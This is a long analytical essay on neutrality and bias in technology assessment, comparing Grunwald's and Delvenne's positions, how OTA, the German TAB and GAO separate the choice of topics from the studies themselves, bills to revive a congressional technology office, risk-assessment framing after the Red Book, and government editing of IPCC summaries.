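In the decisionist model, which Habermas associated with Weber, politicians choose the aims and experts tell them how to reach them. Reason can do little to settle the aims, so the final choice is an act of will. In the technocratic model, the experts are in effect in charge, because politicians can only carry out the course that experts identify as most efficient. Habermas rejected both in favour of a pragmatist model, inspired by the American philosopher John Dewey, in which experts and politicians question each other and answer to public debate. People may discover new aims when they learn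 what a technique makes possible, and may abandon an aim when they learn what they would have to give up for it. A health ministry that wants every scan read within a day might change its mind on hearing that radiologists would have to stop checking each other's work.

The decisionist model puts facts first and judgement after. Grunwald keeps part of this model, insisting that assessors advise and elected politicians decide. But he also holds, like Habermas, that people can give reasons for and against values. An assessor may therefore examine those reasons, point out where values conflict and say which option does better by a stated criterion, such as sustainability, but should not declare one solution right for everybody.

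Grunwald borrows a name for this role from the American political scientist Roger Pielke, whose book *The Honest Broker* (2007) distinguishes four kinds of adviser. Pielke illustrates them with a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. A pure scientist explains the principles of nutrition and leaves. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as how far away the nearest restaurant is. An issue advocate steers the visitor to one restaurant, and an honest broker hands over a guide to all of them.

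Grunwald (2019), in *Role Concepts of Technology Assessment*, argues that an assessor of a particular technology has to be an honest broker. The pure scientist has no contact with those who decide. The arbiter can handle only a small part of the job, because most requests involve values as well as facts. The advocate narrows the choice, whereas an assessor should widen it and take account of people with different values. Grunwald also asks for "equity" among those values in the choice of topics and the research design, as well as in the conclusions. This is stricter than requiring impartial findings, because an office could meet every standard of evidence and still fall short of equity by studying only the questions that interest industry.

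Grunwald's own best example shows how hard the demand is to meet. Few people in Germany were discussing the danger of a long, widespread power cut until the parliament's office began studying it. The project received heavy press coverage while it was still running. After the office published its results, which included a risk of social collapse, the authorities reviewed the country's civil protection. Grunwald concludes that an office can have influence by choosing a topic without favouring any particular remedy. That may be so, but the topic itself helped people who wanted more money for emergency planning, and it drew attention away from whatever else the public might have worried about that year. The findings could therefore be impartial even though the choice of topic was not neutral in its effects.

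Pielke's restaurant guide has a similar problem, since someone must decide which places to list. In the interview with Grunwald and Frigo, Grunwald says that an office that depends on public money might hesitate to criticise economic growth for fear of losing support, and so censor itself. A guide compiled under those conditions would describe every listed option fairly, but the reader would be picking the best of a restricted set, which is the defect Okruhlik found in theories of female behaviour.

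### Where Grunwald and Delvenne part

Pierre Delvenne, a political scientist in Liège, challenged Grunwald at a conference in Vienna in 2018, and they continued the argument in an interview published as Grunwald, Delvenne and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing engagement and neutrality in technology assessment*. They agree that nobody is a neutral agent and that technology assessment is committed to democracy by its history. Both want assessors to include the knowledge and values of people outside government. Both also think assessors must take sides if democracy comes under attack, and Grunwald uses Pielke's term, saying they must then be issue advocates for it.

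Grunwald and Frigo discuss a dictator who orders a study of surveillance systems to find out which one opponents would find hardest to hack. Even if the researchers used sound methods and reached a correct answer, Grunwald would not call the study technology assessment, because its purpose can't be justified and the people under surveillance have no part in it. He thus accepts that a finding can be accurate when its question is indefensible.

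Grunwald and Delvenne begin to disagree over particular technologies. Grunwald thinks that an assessor committed to democracy can and should remain unbiased between, say, wind farms and nuclear power. Delvenne doubts that anyone can be an advocate for democracy and an honest broker between technologies, because technologies are themselves value-laden and assessors keep their commitment to democracy when they assess them.

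Delvenne and Parotte (2018), in *Breaking the myth of neutrality*, point out that European assessment bodies choose topics such as "healthier aging", "sustainable consumption" and "mass surveillance and citizens' rights", each of which contains an idea of a good society before the research starts. One report on ageing urged governments to create a culture of volunteering. Lucivero and colleagues say that exercises meant to give citizens a voice often invite laypeople to discuss ethics but not to question how the experts selected the facts. They add that developers of new foods tend to dismiss people's worry that a product is unnatural, because nobody can measure it.

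These examples show that the questions are not neutral, which Grunwald mostly grants, but not that the findings are biased. A study of surveillance and citizens' rights may still find that a system threatens no rights. To judge whether it could have found that, one has to apply Anderson's test to each study, because the titles alone are not enough evidence.

Delvenne and Parotte's second argument is that claiming to be neutral didn't protect the offices that made the claim. When Republicans closed Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, some of them again accused it of lacking neutrality. Its long-serving director had left two years earlier to become President Clinton's science adviser. The Flemish parliament closed its own institute after thirteen years, with every party except the greens voting for closure. Some politicians still associated the institute with the socialists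 and greens who had promoted it. Delvenne and Parotte suggest that nobody may be willing to take a political risk to save an office that serves everyone equally.

Two closures are weak evidence for this, because nobody knows how long either office would have lasted if it had openly taken sides. The German office has promised neutrality since 1990 and still exists. In both closures, opponents complained that the office leaned to one side, which suggests that a reputation for partisanship contributed to the closures. Delvenne and Parotte concede that right-wing parties may have been correct that some offices leaned left, and say they know of no complaints that an office leaned right.

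As an alternative, they propose the political theory of Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian philosopher who thinks that even rational discussion cannot finally resolve conflicts between basic values. In her view, a healthy democracy turns enemies who want to destroy each other into adversaries who accept each other's right to fight. An assessment office that followed this advice would state its values and the future it hopes for, and would identify its allies and adversaries. Grunwald replied that Delvenne had misread Habermas, for whom consensus is an ideal that guides discussion, not a state that politics reaches. He agreed that conflict drives democracy.

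Disclosure and partisanship are separate parts of this proposal, and the first is much easier to defend. If an office states its values on the first page, readers can check whether those values influenced its choice of questions. Listing its adversaries as well would invite them to ignore even its well-supported findings, and would give its staff a motive to look for evidence against those adversaries. The proposal does not require giving up Habermas. In the interview, Delvenne recommended Mouffe's theory as an addition to the ideas of Dewey and Habermas, and in *Technology assessment and democratic theories*, Delvenne and Parotte look for places where the two kinds of theory overlap.

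In the interview, Grunwald also allowed more room for taking a position than the phrase "honest broker" suggests. He said an assessor may speak up for one technology, for example in the conversion of the energy system, if a fair and inclusive assessment has shown it to be better than the alternatives. The dispute is therefore over whether an assessment can lead to such a preference without having been shaped by it. Grunwald thinks a good procedure can ensure this. Delvenne replies that in practice assessors always favour some futures, such as a carbon-free or a more equal society, and that their reports reflect this.

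Both can be right, depending on the technology. A commitment to democracy bears heavily on the assessment of software that lets the police identify everyone at a demonstration, and there Grunwald's two levels can hardly be separated. It has very little bearing on whether a hospital should buy an AI tool or hire a second radiologist. For cases in between, readers can check an office's past reports. If an office that openly values sustainability has sometimes found that the greener option performs worse, its preference probably didn't determine its findings. If it never has, readers should ask whether the greener option was always better, or whether the office's studies could have shown anything else.

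## How parliaments divide the choice of topic from the study

Parliaments try to prevent bias before a report is finished by giving different decisions to different people. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the German parliament's office (TAB) and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) have divided these decisions differently.

| Decision | OTA, 1972–1995 | TAB | GAO |
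|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a topic | Committee chairs, the board, the director | Any committee or party group | Committees, members, GAO itself |
| Approving it | Board with six members from each party | Research committee, by consensus | GAO |
| Writing the scope | Staff, usually from the request letter | Staff, sometimes with a second look by parliament | Staff |
| Picking the experts | At first the board, later the staff | Staff | Staff, sometimes with the National Academies |
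| Accepting the report | Board, for release | Research committee, without judging the content | GAO |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Under the 1972 law, an assessment could begin only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board. A chair could forward a request from the committee's senior minority member or from a majority of its members, but an ordinary member of Congress could not request an assessment directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus the director, who could not vote. The board's chair alternated between the two chambers. With six votes each, neither party could outvote the other on what to study.

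Equal votes did not keep politics out of the work itself. Board members had their own aides inside the office. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the agency over, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) recounts how the board then stepped back from hiring staff and choosing advisory panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, made it a priority to stay out of party disputes. In 1984 the office declined a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence. The division that other parliaments later admired was thus partly a correction, because the law had balanced the parties' influence over topics but had not stopped politicians from influencing who did the study.

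The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), argues that OTA was neutral because of whom it served. A president's adviser serves one person and benefits from being loyal. OTA served committee chairs from both chambers and, over time, both parties, any of whom might one day vote on its budget. Taking sides would have made enemies among them, so neutrality was the safest way to survive. Grunwald quotes Bimber's observation that the design emphasised "both the appearance and reality" of neutral competence.

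In 1992 and 1993, five staff members of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined how well its reports met that standard. They read 18 reports, two from each of the office's nine programmes, and consulted congressional staff and outside experts. Their study, *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), reported lapses of objectivity in seven of the 18. Four former congressional staff who evaluated a sample of 12 reports found lapses in five, most of them minor. The programme managers had chosen the 18 reports and had little reason to pick their worst, so the true rate may have been higher.

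Hardly any of this was partisan in the ordinary sense. The reviewers heard no complaint that the office consistently favoured Democrats or Republicans. One report made such a one-sided case that it looked like advocacy. Another discussed how to carry out a policy without giving any reason for having it. Elsewhere the reviewers suspected that analysts and their outside readers had shared blind spots. Only a few of the 18 reports included an option for less federal action. The reviewers found this understandable in work for Congress but warned that readers might see it as ideological bias. A board with equal numbers from both parties could hardly have prevented such lapses, because they arose after it had approved the topic.

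The options Congress had to choose from were the weakest part of the reports. In about half the sample, staff developed them by brainstorming, and in about half, the project director did so by "sitting and thinking". Eight of the 18 reports offered little or no analysis of what the options would cost or achieve. Nearly all the project directors admitted spending more effort on describing the problem than on possible solutions.

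Seven reports also contained explicit or implicit recommendations. Many staff believed that the law forbade recommendations, but the reviewers found no ban in the Act and no written policy against them from the board or a director. The office was known for offering options without recommendations, but this was a custom that staff often broke. Several congressional staff told the reviewers that if the evidence overwhelmingly favours one way of reaching a stated goal, the office may be obliged to say so. The reviewers judged that three of the reports had made well-supported recommendations of this kind.

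Thirteen of the 18 reports started from a problem that somebody wanted to fix, usually one named in the request letter. The other five started from a technology whose effects nobody yet knew. The reviewers rated the policy analysis higher in the 13, but doubted that the difference meant much in so small a sample. If it was real, the office, which Congress had founded to give early warnings, produced better policy analysis on problems that politicians had already noticed.

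The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) won respect for its neutrality. A 1993 study by two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, found it "highly credible" with members of both parties, according to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*. But the new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995. Bimber attributes the closure mainly to budget politics. Republican leaders wanted to show that Congress would cut its own spending, and OTA was Congress's smallest support agency. Because OTA served all members, few depended on it enough to fight for it.

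The Federation of American Scientists is blunter and blames a lack of demand, saying too few members ever used the office. The rule that only chairs could request studies probably contributed, as did delays, since reports sometimes arrived after Congress had decided. The Federation also cites research showing that most efforts to make scientific advice more credible, more legitimate or more relevant to decisions weaken the other two qualities. Keeping politicians away from the work may have made OTA more trustworthy but less useful to them.

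Critics accused some reports of bias, and people more easily believe such accusations about an office they have never used. The board had equal numbers from each party, but it could not protect the office because a simple majority of Congress decided the budget. In 1995 the House did not formally appoint its members of the board.

### The German parliament's office

The Bundestag keeps the choice of topics but contracts out the studies. Every five years it invites bids to run its technology assessment office, TAB, so the researchers work for a scientific institute and not for parliament. About every 18 months, all committees and party groups may submit topics. In recent rounds they have submitted 40 to 50, of which the office can manage about 12. Its staff assess the topics against scientific criteria, practical considerations and their resources, and draft a programme. The research committee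 discusses the draft and approves it by consensus.

Germany has the consensus rule because the governing parties normally hold a majority on every committee, so a majority vote would let them decide what parliament may investigate. Grunwald, who heads TAB, says the rule stops the majority from suppressing the minority's topics, and credits it with sparing the office the party-political trouble OTA ran into.

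A group that can block a programme can also block a topic, so consensus might keep out the topics that divide the parties most. TAB's record suggests that this happens less than one would expect. The office has studied stem cells, autonomous weapons, genetic testing of embryos and climate engineering, all contentious subjects in German politics. The committee approves a whole portfolio, so a party may accept a topic it dislikes to get one it wants. Consensus may limit the questions asked about a subject more than the choice of subject. For example, all parties might accept a study of how autonomous weapons could develop, but not one of whether the German army should buy them. Without a public record of rejected requests and changes to their wording, outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

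The office's draft more obviously weakens the separation between choosing topics and studying them. Between 28 and 38 requests fail in each round, and TAB's staff make the first selection. Grunwald writes that the political discussion "sometimes leads to thematic shifts and adjustments", which suggests that much of the draft usually survives. The criteria can also favour some topics, even if staff apply them fairly. Researchers can do more with a request about the energy use of data centres, for which some measurements exist, than with one about how AI changes the work of rural doctors, for which there may be almost none. It is sensible to choose the study that is more likely to succeed, but doing so favours topics that researchers have already measured.

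TAB also looks for trends on its own. In 2023 it introduced a "Resilience Radar" to search for developments that could endanger critical infrastructure, and the first report covered energy, food and transport. Parliament's committees still make the final decision on full studies, but the risks TAB reports to them will influence what they ask for.

Sometimes the staff begin with a preliminary study, which reviews existing knowledge and compares possible questions and designs. Parliament can then refine the topic and scope. In the invented hospital, the staff might use such a study to tell the health committee that it could compare the AI tool with one radiologist, which would be cheap and quick, or with two, which would take a year longer. The politicians would still be choosing what the full study could find, but they would do so knowingly. TAB does preliminary studies only occasionally.

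Once the scope is fixed, parliament leaves the study to the office, which commissions reports from scientific institutions, evaluates them and combines them into one text with possible courses of action. The staff therefore choose the outside experts, and that choice can influence the findings. The office's contractual independence protects the choice from political pressure, but it also means that no party group checks whether the experts represent more than one school of thought.

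At the end, the research committee formally approves the report. Approval means only that the office has done what the commission required, and the political debate starts afterwards. A party can therefore accept a report without endorsing findings it dislikes. If approval implied agreement and the committee had to reach consensus, any party could block an unwelcome report, and researchers would probably write with that vote in mind.

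The parties can then use the findings as they like. The Christian Democrats, for instance, sent the European Parliament TAB's study of the yearly clock changes through their European party. In 2019 the Parliament backed ending the changes, provided the member states agreed on a common schedule.

TAB shares some of OTA's weaknesses. After each election, 60% to 80% of committee members are new, and most have never heard of the office. Grunwald suspects that TAB's balance makes it less attractive to the media, which prefer polarising statements. Yet the Bundestag approved TAB's latest mandate unanimously in 2023. One reason may be that every party group can submit topics, so each has something to lose if the office closes. Only a minority of OTA's potential clients had such a stake in its survival.

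Other parliaments divide the work differently. Members of the French National Assembly and Senate lead their own assessment office and take responsibility for the studies as well as the topics, which makes them more likely to use the results. The Dutch Rathenau Institute belongs to the Royal Academy of Sciences and has only a loose connection to politics, so it is harder for members of parliament to influence its results.

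### The Government Accountability Office

GAO, which has had a separate office for science and technology since 2019, has no board of politicians to approve topics and no consensus rule. Committees and members of Congress send it requests, and Congress can also instruct it through a law or a committee's report on a bill. For example, a Senate report on the defence bill for 2025 called on GAO to review how the Pentagon oversees "responsible AI", its programme for adopting AI safely and lawfully.

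GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment published in November, shows how scope limits a report. The European network EPTA lists what appears to be the same study as *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, with a start date of May 2026 and four questions: how AI has affected what attackers can do, how defenders use AI and benefit from it, what challenges defenders face in using it, and what policy options, if any, could support various goals.

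The wording of the four questions affects which answers GAO could give. The words "if any" allowed it to conclude that no option would help, and it could have answered the question about attackers by saying that little has changed. The question about defenders, however, is worded as if AI benefits them. GAO found that AI helps attackers produce convincing fake messages and run several stages of an attack with little human involvement, and that AI helps defenders analyse network traffic and find weaknesses in software. Both findings are useful to a security officer, but a legislator deciding whether to restrict the release of powerful models would also want to know which side gains more, which none of the questions required GAO to estimate.

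The sources GAO relies on may also affect which attacks Congress hears about. Its summary describes two from 2026. In one, an attacker used AI agents to test malicious software against security products. In the other, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords. GAO took both from industry reports, and the firms that write such reports often sell protection against the attacks they describe. That is no reason to doubt that the attacks happened.

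In May 2026 GAO also published a framework for comparing countries' competitiveness in AI. Its first step is to select the "targeted outcomes" that an assessment will cover. Analysts then choose indicators, analyse data and develop policy options. In GAO's example, a policymaker wants to help American companies export AI, and analysts might rank countries by their influence over global technology standards. A political aim openly determines the question, but the analysts still have to decide what to measure. Another team might have measured foreign sales instead, and a country could easily be first on one list and fourth on the other. Neither ranking would be biased, and the policymaker might never learn that the analysts could have used a different measure.

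GAO makes no recommendations in its technology assessments, but it does in other reports. In its October 2026 review of military AI, GAO recommended that the Pentagon's chief AI office define roles in a forum for coordinating responsible AI, and that Congress consider ordering the department to act on earlier GAO advice. The difference is justified because the Pentagon had already adopted responsible AI as its goal, so GAO could say what would help reach it, whereas Congress had yet to choose among the "various policy goals" in the cybersecurity assessment.

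The agency also decides part of its own agenda. Its strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 makes oversight of AI a priority, including AI's risks, international competition and how well regulation works, according to FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*. Congress can ask for something else at any time, but an agency that has hired AI specialists and planned several years of work around them is better able to accept some requests than others.

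### Proposals for a new office in Congress

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so in principle it could revive OTA by funding it and appointing a board. Five House members, four Democrats and the Republican Jay Obernolte, want to change the law first. On 29 October 2026 they introduced a bill to bring the office back as the Congressional Office of Technology (*Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The sponsors promise "unbiased" assessments, as the founders did in 1972.

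The House bill to revive Congress's technology office has a rule for choosing topics that goes further than the old office's. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, a bipartisan board of senators and representatives would set priorities and approve major assessments. The board would also have to balance, as far as practicable, the number of assessments from each party's requesters. Every year the director would report how many requests from each party the office had received and completed, and the board would publish the figures.

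Publishing the figures would be an improvement, because outsiders could check the balance, though they would have to decide what balance means. Suppose members of one party send in 20 requests, members of the other send in 60, and the office completes 12 from each. The totals are equal, but 60% of one party's requests succeeded and only 20% of the other's. If the office divided the same 24 studies in proportion to the requests, it would complete 6 and 18, or 30% of each party's requests. Equal numbers favour the party that makes fewer requests. The bill uses equal numbers, which is probably the safer choice, since a party could increase a proportional share by filing more requests.

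Neither version would have caught most of the lapses that OTA's reviewers found in 1993. An assessment requested by Republicans can be matched by a Democratic request and still rest on a premise that both parties share. A topic that interests neither party would have no requester. The bill partly covers that gap by directing the office to scan for emerging trends and report them to Congress.

Individual members and committees could also get technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to respond within 14 calendar days. This would address the complaints that too few members used OTA and that its reports came too late. But the balancing rule covers only formal assessments. If most requests were for quick answers, much of the office's influence would come from work that the board had not approved. Two weeks is also too short to assemble a panel of people who disagree,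 so the answer would depend heavily on which staff member handled the request.

An earlier version of the bill, summarised in *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023) from Sen. Luján's office, would have let any member propose an assessment for the board to consider, ending the privilege of committee chairs. Neither that bill nor the ones before it advanced. The new bill had about two months left to pass when its sponsors introduced it and specifies no budget, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. The most recent funding request was for 6 million dollars, which 34 House Democrats endorsed in a letter in May 2025, as Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported. OTA had 21.3 million dollars in its last full year, not adjusted for inflation.

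The Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so the sponsors may have a better chance next year. But some Democrats prefer a special committee on AI, although incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own powers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The majority would normally choose such a committee's questions and most of its witnesses. A party that has just won may find this more attractive than a board on which it has only half the votes.

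The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that Congress created, released two other draft bills in July 2026, and neither includes a bipartisan board to choose topics. The commission's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would establish GAO's existing science and technology office in law, with $13.4 million a year and "complete research independence" for its staff. Any committee or member could request work, and the director could start some without a request. The office would also tell each new Congress which subjects it might analyse.

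The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a separate science adviser, who would also provide assessments to any committee or member who asked. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who both normally come from the majority in their chamber, would appoint the adviser from a list of six congressional researchers. The researchers' backgrounds offer some protection against a partisan choice. But either chamber could dismiss the adviser by its own resolution, so a majority in one chamber could remove an adviser whose assessment it disliked. The adviser would also arrange monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders, but the draft makes no similar provision for the industry's critics.

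Letting every member request studies makes the sorting of requests more important. If one in ten of Congress's 535 voting members asked for a study, the office would have more requests than TAB, the German office, receives in a round, and TAB can handle about 12. The FUTURES draft lets the director "organize" the requests in whatever way makes the work faster and more efficient. In practice, the director would choose most of the topics, without the consensus rule that limits TAB's draft or the annual figures that would let anyone check the result.

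## How risk regulators and the UN climate panel divided science from policy

Parliaments separate the people who choose a topic from the people who study it. Regulators of dangerous chemicals have instead tried to separate the question of how dangerous a substance is from the question of what to do about it. In the 1970s, US agencies such as the EPA answered both, and critics suspected officials of adjusting the science to justify restricting a chemical or leaving it alone. Congress ordered a study of whether a separate body should do the science. A committee of the National Academies published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which regulators call the Red Book.

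### What the Red Book separated

The committee called work on the first question "risk assessment", meaning the use of the available facts to describe how exposure to a substance affects people's health. It called weighing the possible responses, with their costs and political consequences, and choosing one "risk management". In up to four steps, assessors ask whether the substance causes a disease, how much more common the disease becomes as the dose rises, how much of the substance people take in, and how large the resulting risk is.

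The Red Book committee found that assessors repeatedly reach points where the data run out and they have to choose among several plausible ways to proceed. It listed 25 such points in deciding whether a substance causes cancer, and another 13 in relating cancer to dose. According to Millstone (2010), in *Technology Assessment Policies*, most readers nevertheless took the Red Book to say that regulators can and should keep science and policy apart, and in the 1990s the OECD and the European Union adopted it in that sense.

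One of the 13 concerns the formula for estimating the effects of low doses from those of high ones. Researchers give laboratory animals high doses because too few fall ill at low doses to detect an effect, but regulators need to know the effects of the low doses people are exposed to. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the National Academies' Red Book, compares three formulas for a cancer-causing nitrosamine. The estimated dose that gives cancer to one rat in a million is 0.03 parts per billion with the first formula, 0.04 with the second and 2.7 with the third. If a regulator set the limit at that dose, feed containing 1 part per billion would have about 33 times the limit with the first formula and well below the limit with the third.

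More testing would hardly help. The largest animal study on record had used 24,000 animals and still could not measure an increase in tumours below 1%, while regulators often worry about risks a thousand times smaller. Knowledge of biology rules out some formulas but leaves several possible. The committee said that an assessor who picks the strictest of these because it is better to overprotect the public is making a policy choice. It wrote that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine" some of the choices, which it called "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the later decision about what to do.

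The committee therefore advised Congress against a separate organisation. Moving the scientists would not give them better data, and it would make them slower to respond to what regulators needed. The committee wanted each agency to publish a written assessment that explained its choices, and it wanted all agencies to follow the same guidelines on which formula or assumption to use when the data are insufficient.

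Common guidelines prevent an official who wants to ban a particular chemical from switching to a stricter formula for that chemical alone. But the guidelines still contain an attitude to risk, which applies to every chemical. People can at least read the guidelines and argue about that attitude before they know which products it will affect.

### Who decides what the problem is

The Red Book barely covered the stage before the first step, when someone decides which danger to assess and against what alternatives. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) made that stage its main subject. It held that a good assessment must get the science right and also get "the right science", meaning the science that helps with the decision people face.

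*Understanding Risk* collected cases in which the way officials defined the problem spoiled a competent analysis. In one, a company proposed a plant for cleaning polluted soil in Chester, Pennsylvania, a poor and mostly Black industrial city of about 40,000 people that already had two oil refineries, a waste incinerator and several contaminated sites. The state planned to calculate how much risk the plant would add. Residents objected that they were already bearing more than their share, and the EPA's regional office then agreed to study all the pollution in Chester together. A plant that adds little risk can easily pass a study like the state's even where the existing burden is large, but the EPA's study would at least show that burden.

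California sprayed the insecticide malathion from the air against the Mediterranean fruit fly, and scientists argued about how much of it people would breathe in. Spraying could wipe out flies that had just arrived on imported fruit, but some entomologists thought the flies had been breeding in California for years. If so, spraying could not eliminate them, and the useful comparison was between insecticide and biological control. Critics also pointed out that the state had a motive to treat the flies as new arrivals, because a short spraying campaign could persuade foreign buyers that its fruit was free of flies. Even careful measurements of malathion exposure couldn't show whether the flies were new arrivals or an established population.

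The committee's remedy was to have officials, scientists and the people affected discuss the problem together before the analysis starts, and again as results come in. It also wanted organisations to protect the analysis itself from political pressure. Because such discussion takes time, the committee accepted that a standard procedure is enough for most routine approvals. If there was doubt about whether it was enough, though, the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to keep people out of the discussion.

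By 2009 the slowness of assessments had also become a problem. EPA had been assessing trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, since the 1980s and still hadn't finished. *Science and Decisions* (2009), a report by another committee of the National Academies, kept the Red Book's four steps but added a phase before them, in which officials, assessors and affected people list the possible responses and work out what they need to know to choose among them. Assessors, who had been asking how likely and how serious the harm from a substance was, would now ask how much each response would reduce it.

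This makes an assessment more useful, but it gives great influence to whoever writes the list. Suppose a solvent has leaked into a town's groundwater, and the list contains filtering the water, closing the well and doing nothing. The assessors may find that filtering saves the most lives, but they can't find that the factory should have switched to another solvent, because that option wasn't on the list. For this reason, the 2009 committee wanted the people affected to help write the list. It also feared that managers who helped plan an assessment would start steering its results, and asked EPA to run trial projects that would check, among other things, whether its safeguards against this worked.

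The committee also noticed that assessors usually have good studies of only a few of the chemicals at a polluted site. The others get no risk estimate, so they have no weight in the decision, as if they had been shown to be harmless. The same problem arose when the energy economists omitted effects they could not price. The committee asked EPA to state its assumptions about such chemicals instead of implicitly treating their risk as zero. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) later extended the approach to uncertainty about technology and costs, which analysts had examined less than uncertainty about health.

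### Millstone's line and the circles it replaces

People who accept that science and policy influence each other sometimes draw the whole process as a circle, in which assessment leads to management, management to communication, communication to evaluation, and evaluation back to assessment. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the International Risk Governance Council have published diagrams of this kind. Millstone, who studies science policy, finds them more realistic than the Red Book's two boxes but of little use, and quotes the economist Chris Freeman's remark that a map with every detail of the terrain helps nobody find the way. If everything depends on everything else, a reformer can't tell where to begin, and an outsider has no obvious place to enter the process.

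The alternative is also a sequence of steps, but it starts from aims instead of facts. Policymakers first publish their framing assumptions, the choices that determine what counts as relevant before anyone gathers evidence. Scientists then assess the technology within those assumptions. Finally, policymakers decide, taking account of costs, alternatives and what the public will accept. Information travels in both directions, so scientists can tell a minister that the question has no answer or leaves out something important. Weber had also put political aims first, but Millstone thinks ministers can no longer set their aims alone, because they need scientists to tell them which new risks and benefits exist.

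Millstone and colleagues sorted the framing assumptions of food regulators into three kinds. The examples in the last column show what each might settle.

| Framing assumption | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | Which effects and which evidence count | Does the study cover people who spray a weed killer, or only people who eat the crop? |
| Procedural | How assessors work and report | Do they publish their disagreements, or only what all of them accept? |
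| Interpretative | How to read the data | How many positive animal studies make a substance a probable carcinogen? |

A version of this model is already an international rule. The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets food standards that matter in trade because a member of the World Trade Organization that refuses food meeting them needs a scientific risk assessment to justify the refusal. Since 2003, the Codex manual has required policymakers to settle "risk assessment policy" before an assessment starts, in consultation with the assessors and all other interested parties. The Red Book had used that term for choices that scientists make during their work. Under the Codex rule, policymakers make those choices before the work begins.

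Governments followed the rule only partly. In 2008 Millstone and colleagues looked at Britain, Germany, the United States, Japan, Argentina and Codex itself. Policymakers in all six gave assessors some guidance, but none covered all three kinds of assumption. The assessors settled the rest, and Millstone complains that readers then mistook these policy judgements for science.

Publishing the assumptions doesn't make them fair. A ministry friendly to manufacturers could announce that assessors will consider only the pure chemical in food, and impartial scientists would then answer a question that suits the manufacturers. But because the restriction would be public, critics could object at once. In the glyphosate dispute, an outsider had to count several hundred tests to show how much the agencies' assessments differed in scope.

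Interpretative assumptions carry a greater danger. Rudner's argument allows a minister to decide which mistake would be worse, and so how much doubt to tolerate. But if the minister may also decide how many positive studies count as proof, he or she can set the standard so high that no substance ever meets it. Assessors can reduce this danger by reporting how strong the evidence is as well as whether it meets the official standard, so that readers who would set a different standard can still use the result.

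When information travels in both directions, the line differs less from the circle than Millstone suggests. Its main advantage over the circle is probably that it has a clear starting point, where someone in office has to state the assumptions.

### How the climate panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, summarises research on climate change for governments. It aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The UN General Assembly borrowed this formula in 2025 for its own scientific panel on AI. Governments approve the outline of each IPCC report. Scientists, many of them nominated by governments, then write the report and answer reviewers' comments. Finally, governments approve a short summary for policymakers, line by line.

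The third part of the panel's fifth assessment, on how to limit climate change, appeared in April 2014. According to the climate researcher Brigitte Knopf, it had 235 authors, some 900 outside reviewers, more than 2,000 pages and a 33-page summary. The governments had approved the outline in 2009. They accept the long report as a whole, but according to *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, they must all agree on the summary's wording and charts, and can delete passages they cannot agree on.

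So the panel partly follows Millstone's order, but politicians edit the findings before acting on them. The German parliament's committee avoids this by approving TAB's reports without judging their content.

The people who lead the panel are not clearly separate from governments either. In 2014, the panel's expert advisers on conflicts of interest saw an "inherent conflict of interest" in member governments nominating its leading officers, some of whom might also belong to delegations negotiating climate treaties (IPCC, 2014). The panel's conflict-of-interest committee thought the panel's scientific authority would be safest if elected leaders stayed out of such negotiations. Several delegations rejected this. Some argued, fairly, that poorer countries have too few climate experts to keep the two roles apart, but this doesn't remove the conflict.

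### Countries sorted by income

The draft summary of 2014 had included charts that divided the world's emissions among groups of countries, in some cases by income. The choice of groups can change what a reader learns. In an invented example, all developing countries together raise their yearly emissions from 20 units to 32, or by 60%. When they are split by income, the richest group goes from 10 to 21, the middle group from 7 to 8, and the poorest stays at 3. A negotiator who sees only the total might ask all developing countries to do more, while one who sees the same data split by income might ask only the richest of them.

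Many delegations objected. Carbon Brief explains that industrialised countries disliked charts of past emissions, which imply that they owe the most, while emerging economies did not want to accept responsibility for most of the recent growth. Some also found the categories too crude, because countries with similar incomes can have very different energy policies. In Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*, one report author described the last session, which ran from nine on Friday morning to half past seven on Saturday with an hour and a half of breaks. By the end, governments had removed every reference in the summary to the parts of the main report that mention income groups. The author thought the scientists might have prevented this by jointly threatening to withdraw their names, but nobody organised such a threat at half past four in the morning.

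The headline blames Saudi Arabia, and the author says the country got its way. But the IPCC's minutes list 13 delegations with reservations about the income groups, including India, Egypt, Bolivia and the Maldives, which have little in common with an oil exporter and are in some cases very exposed to climate change. They had a reason to object, because the 1992 climate treaty placed the heaviest duties on a fixed list of industrialised countries. Under a classification by income, countries move up as they grow richer, and it is easy to conclude that their duties should grow too. A chart that uses this classification is accurate but not neutral between the parties to the negotiation.

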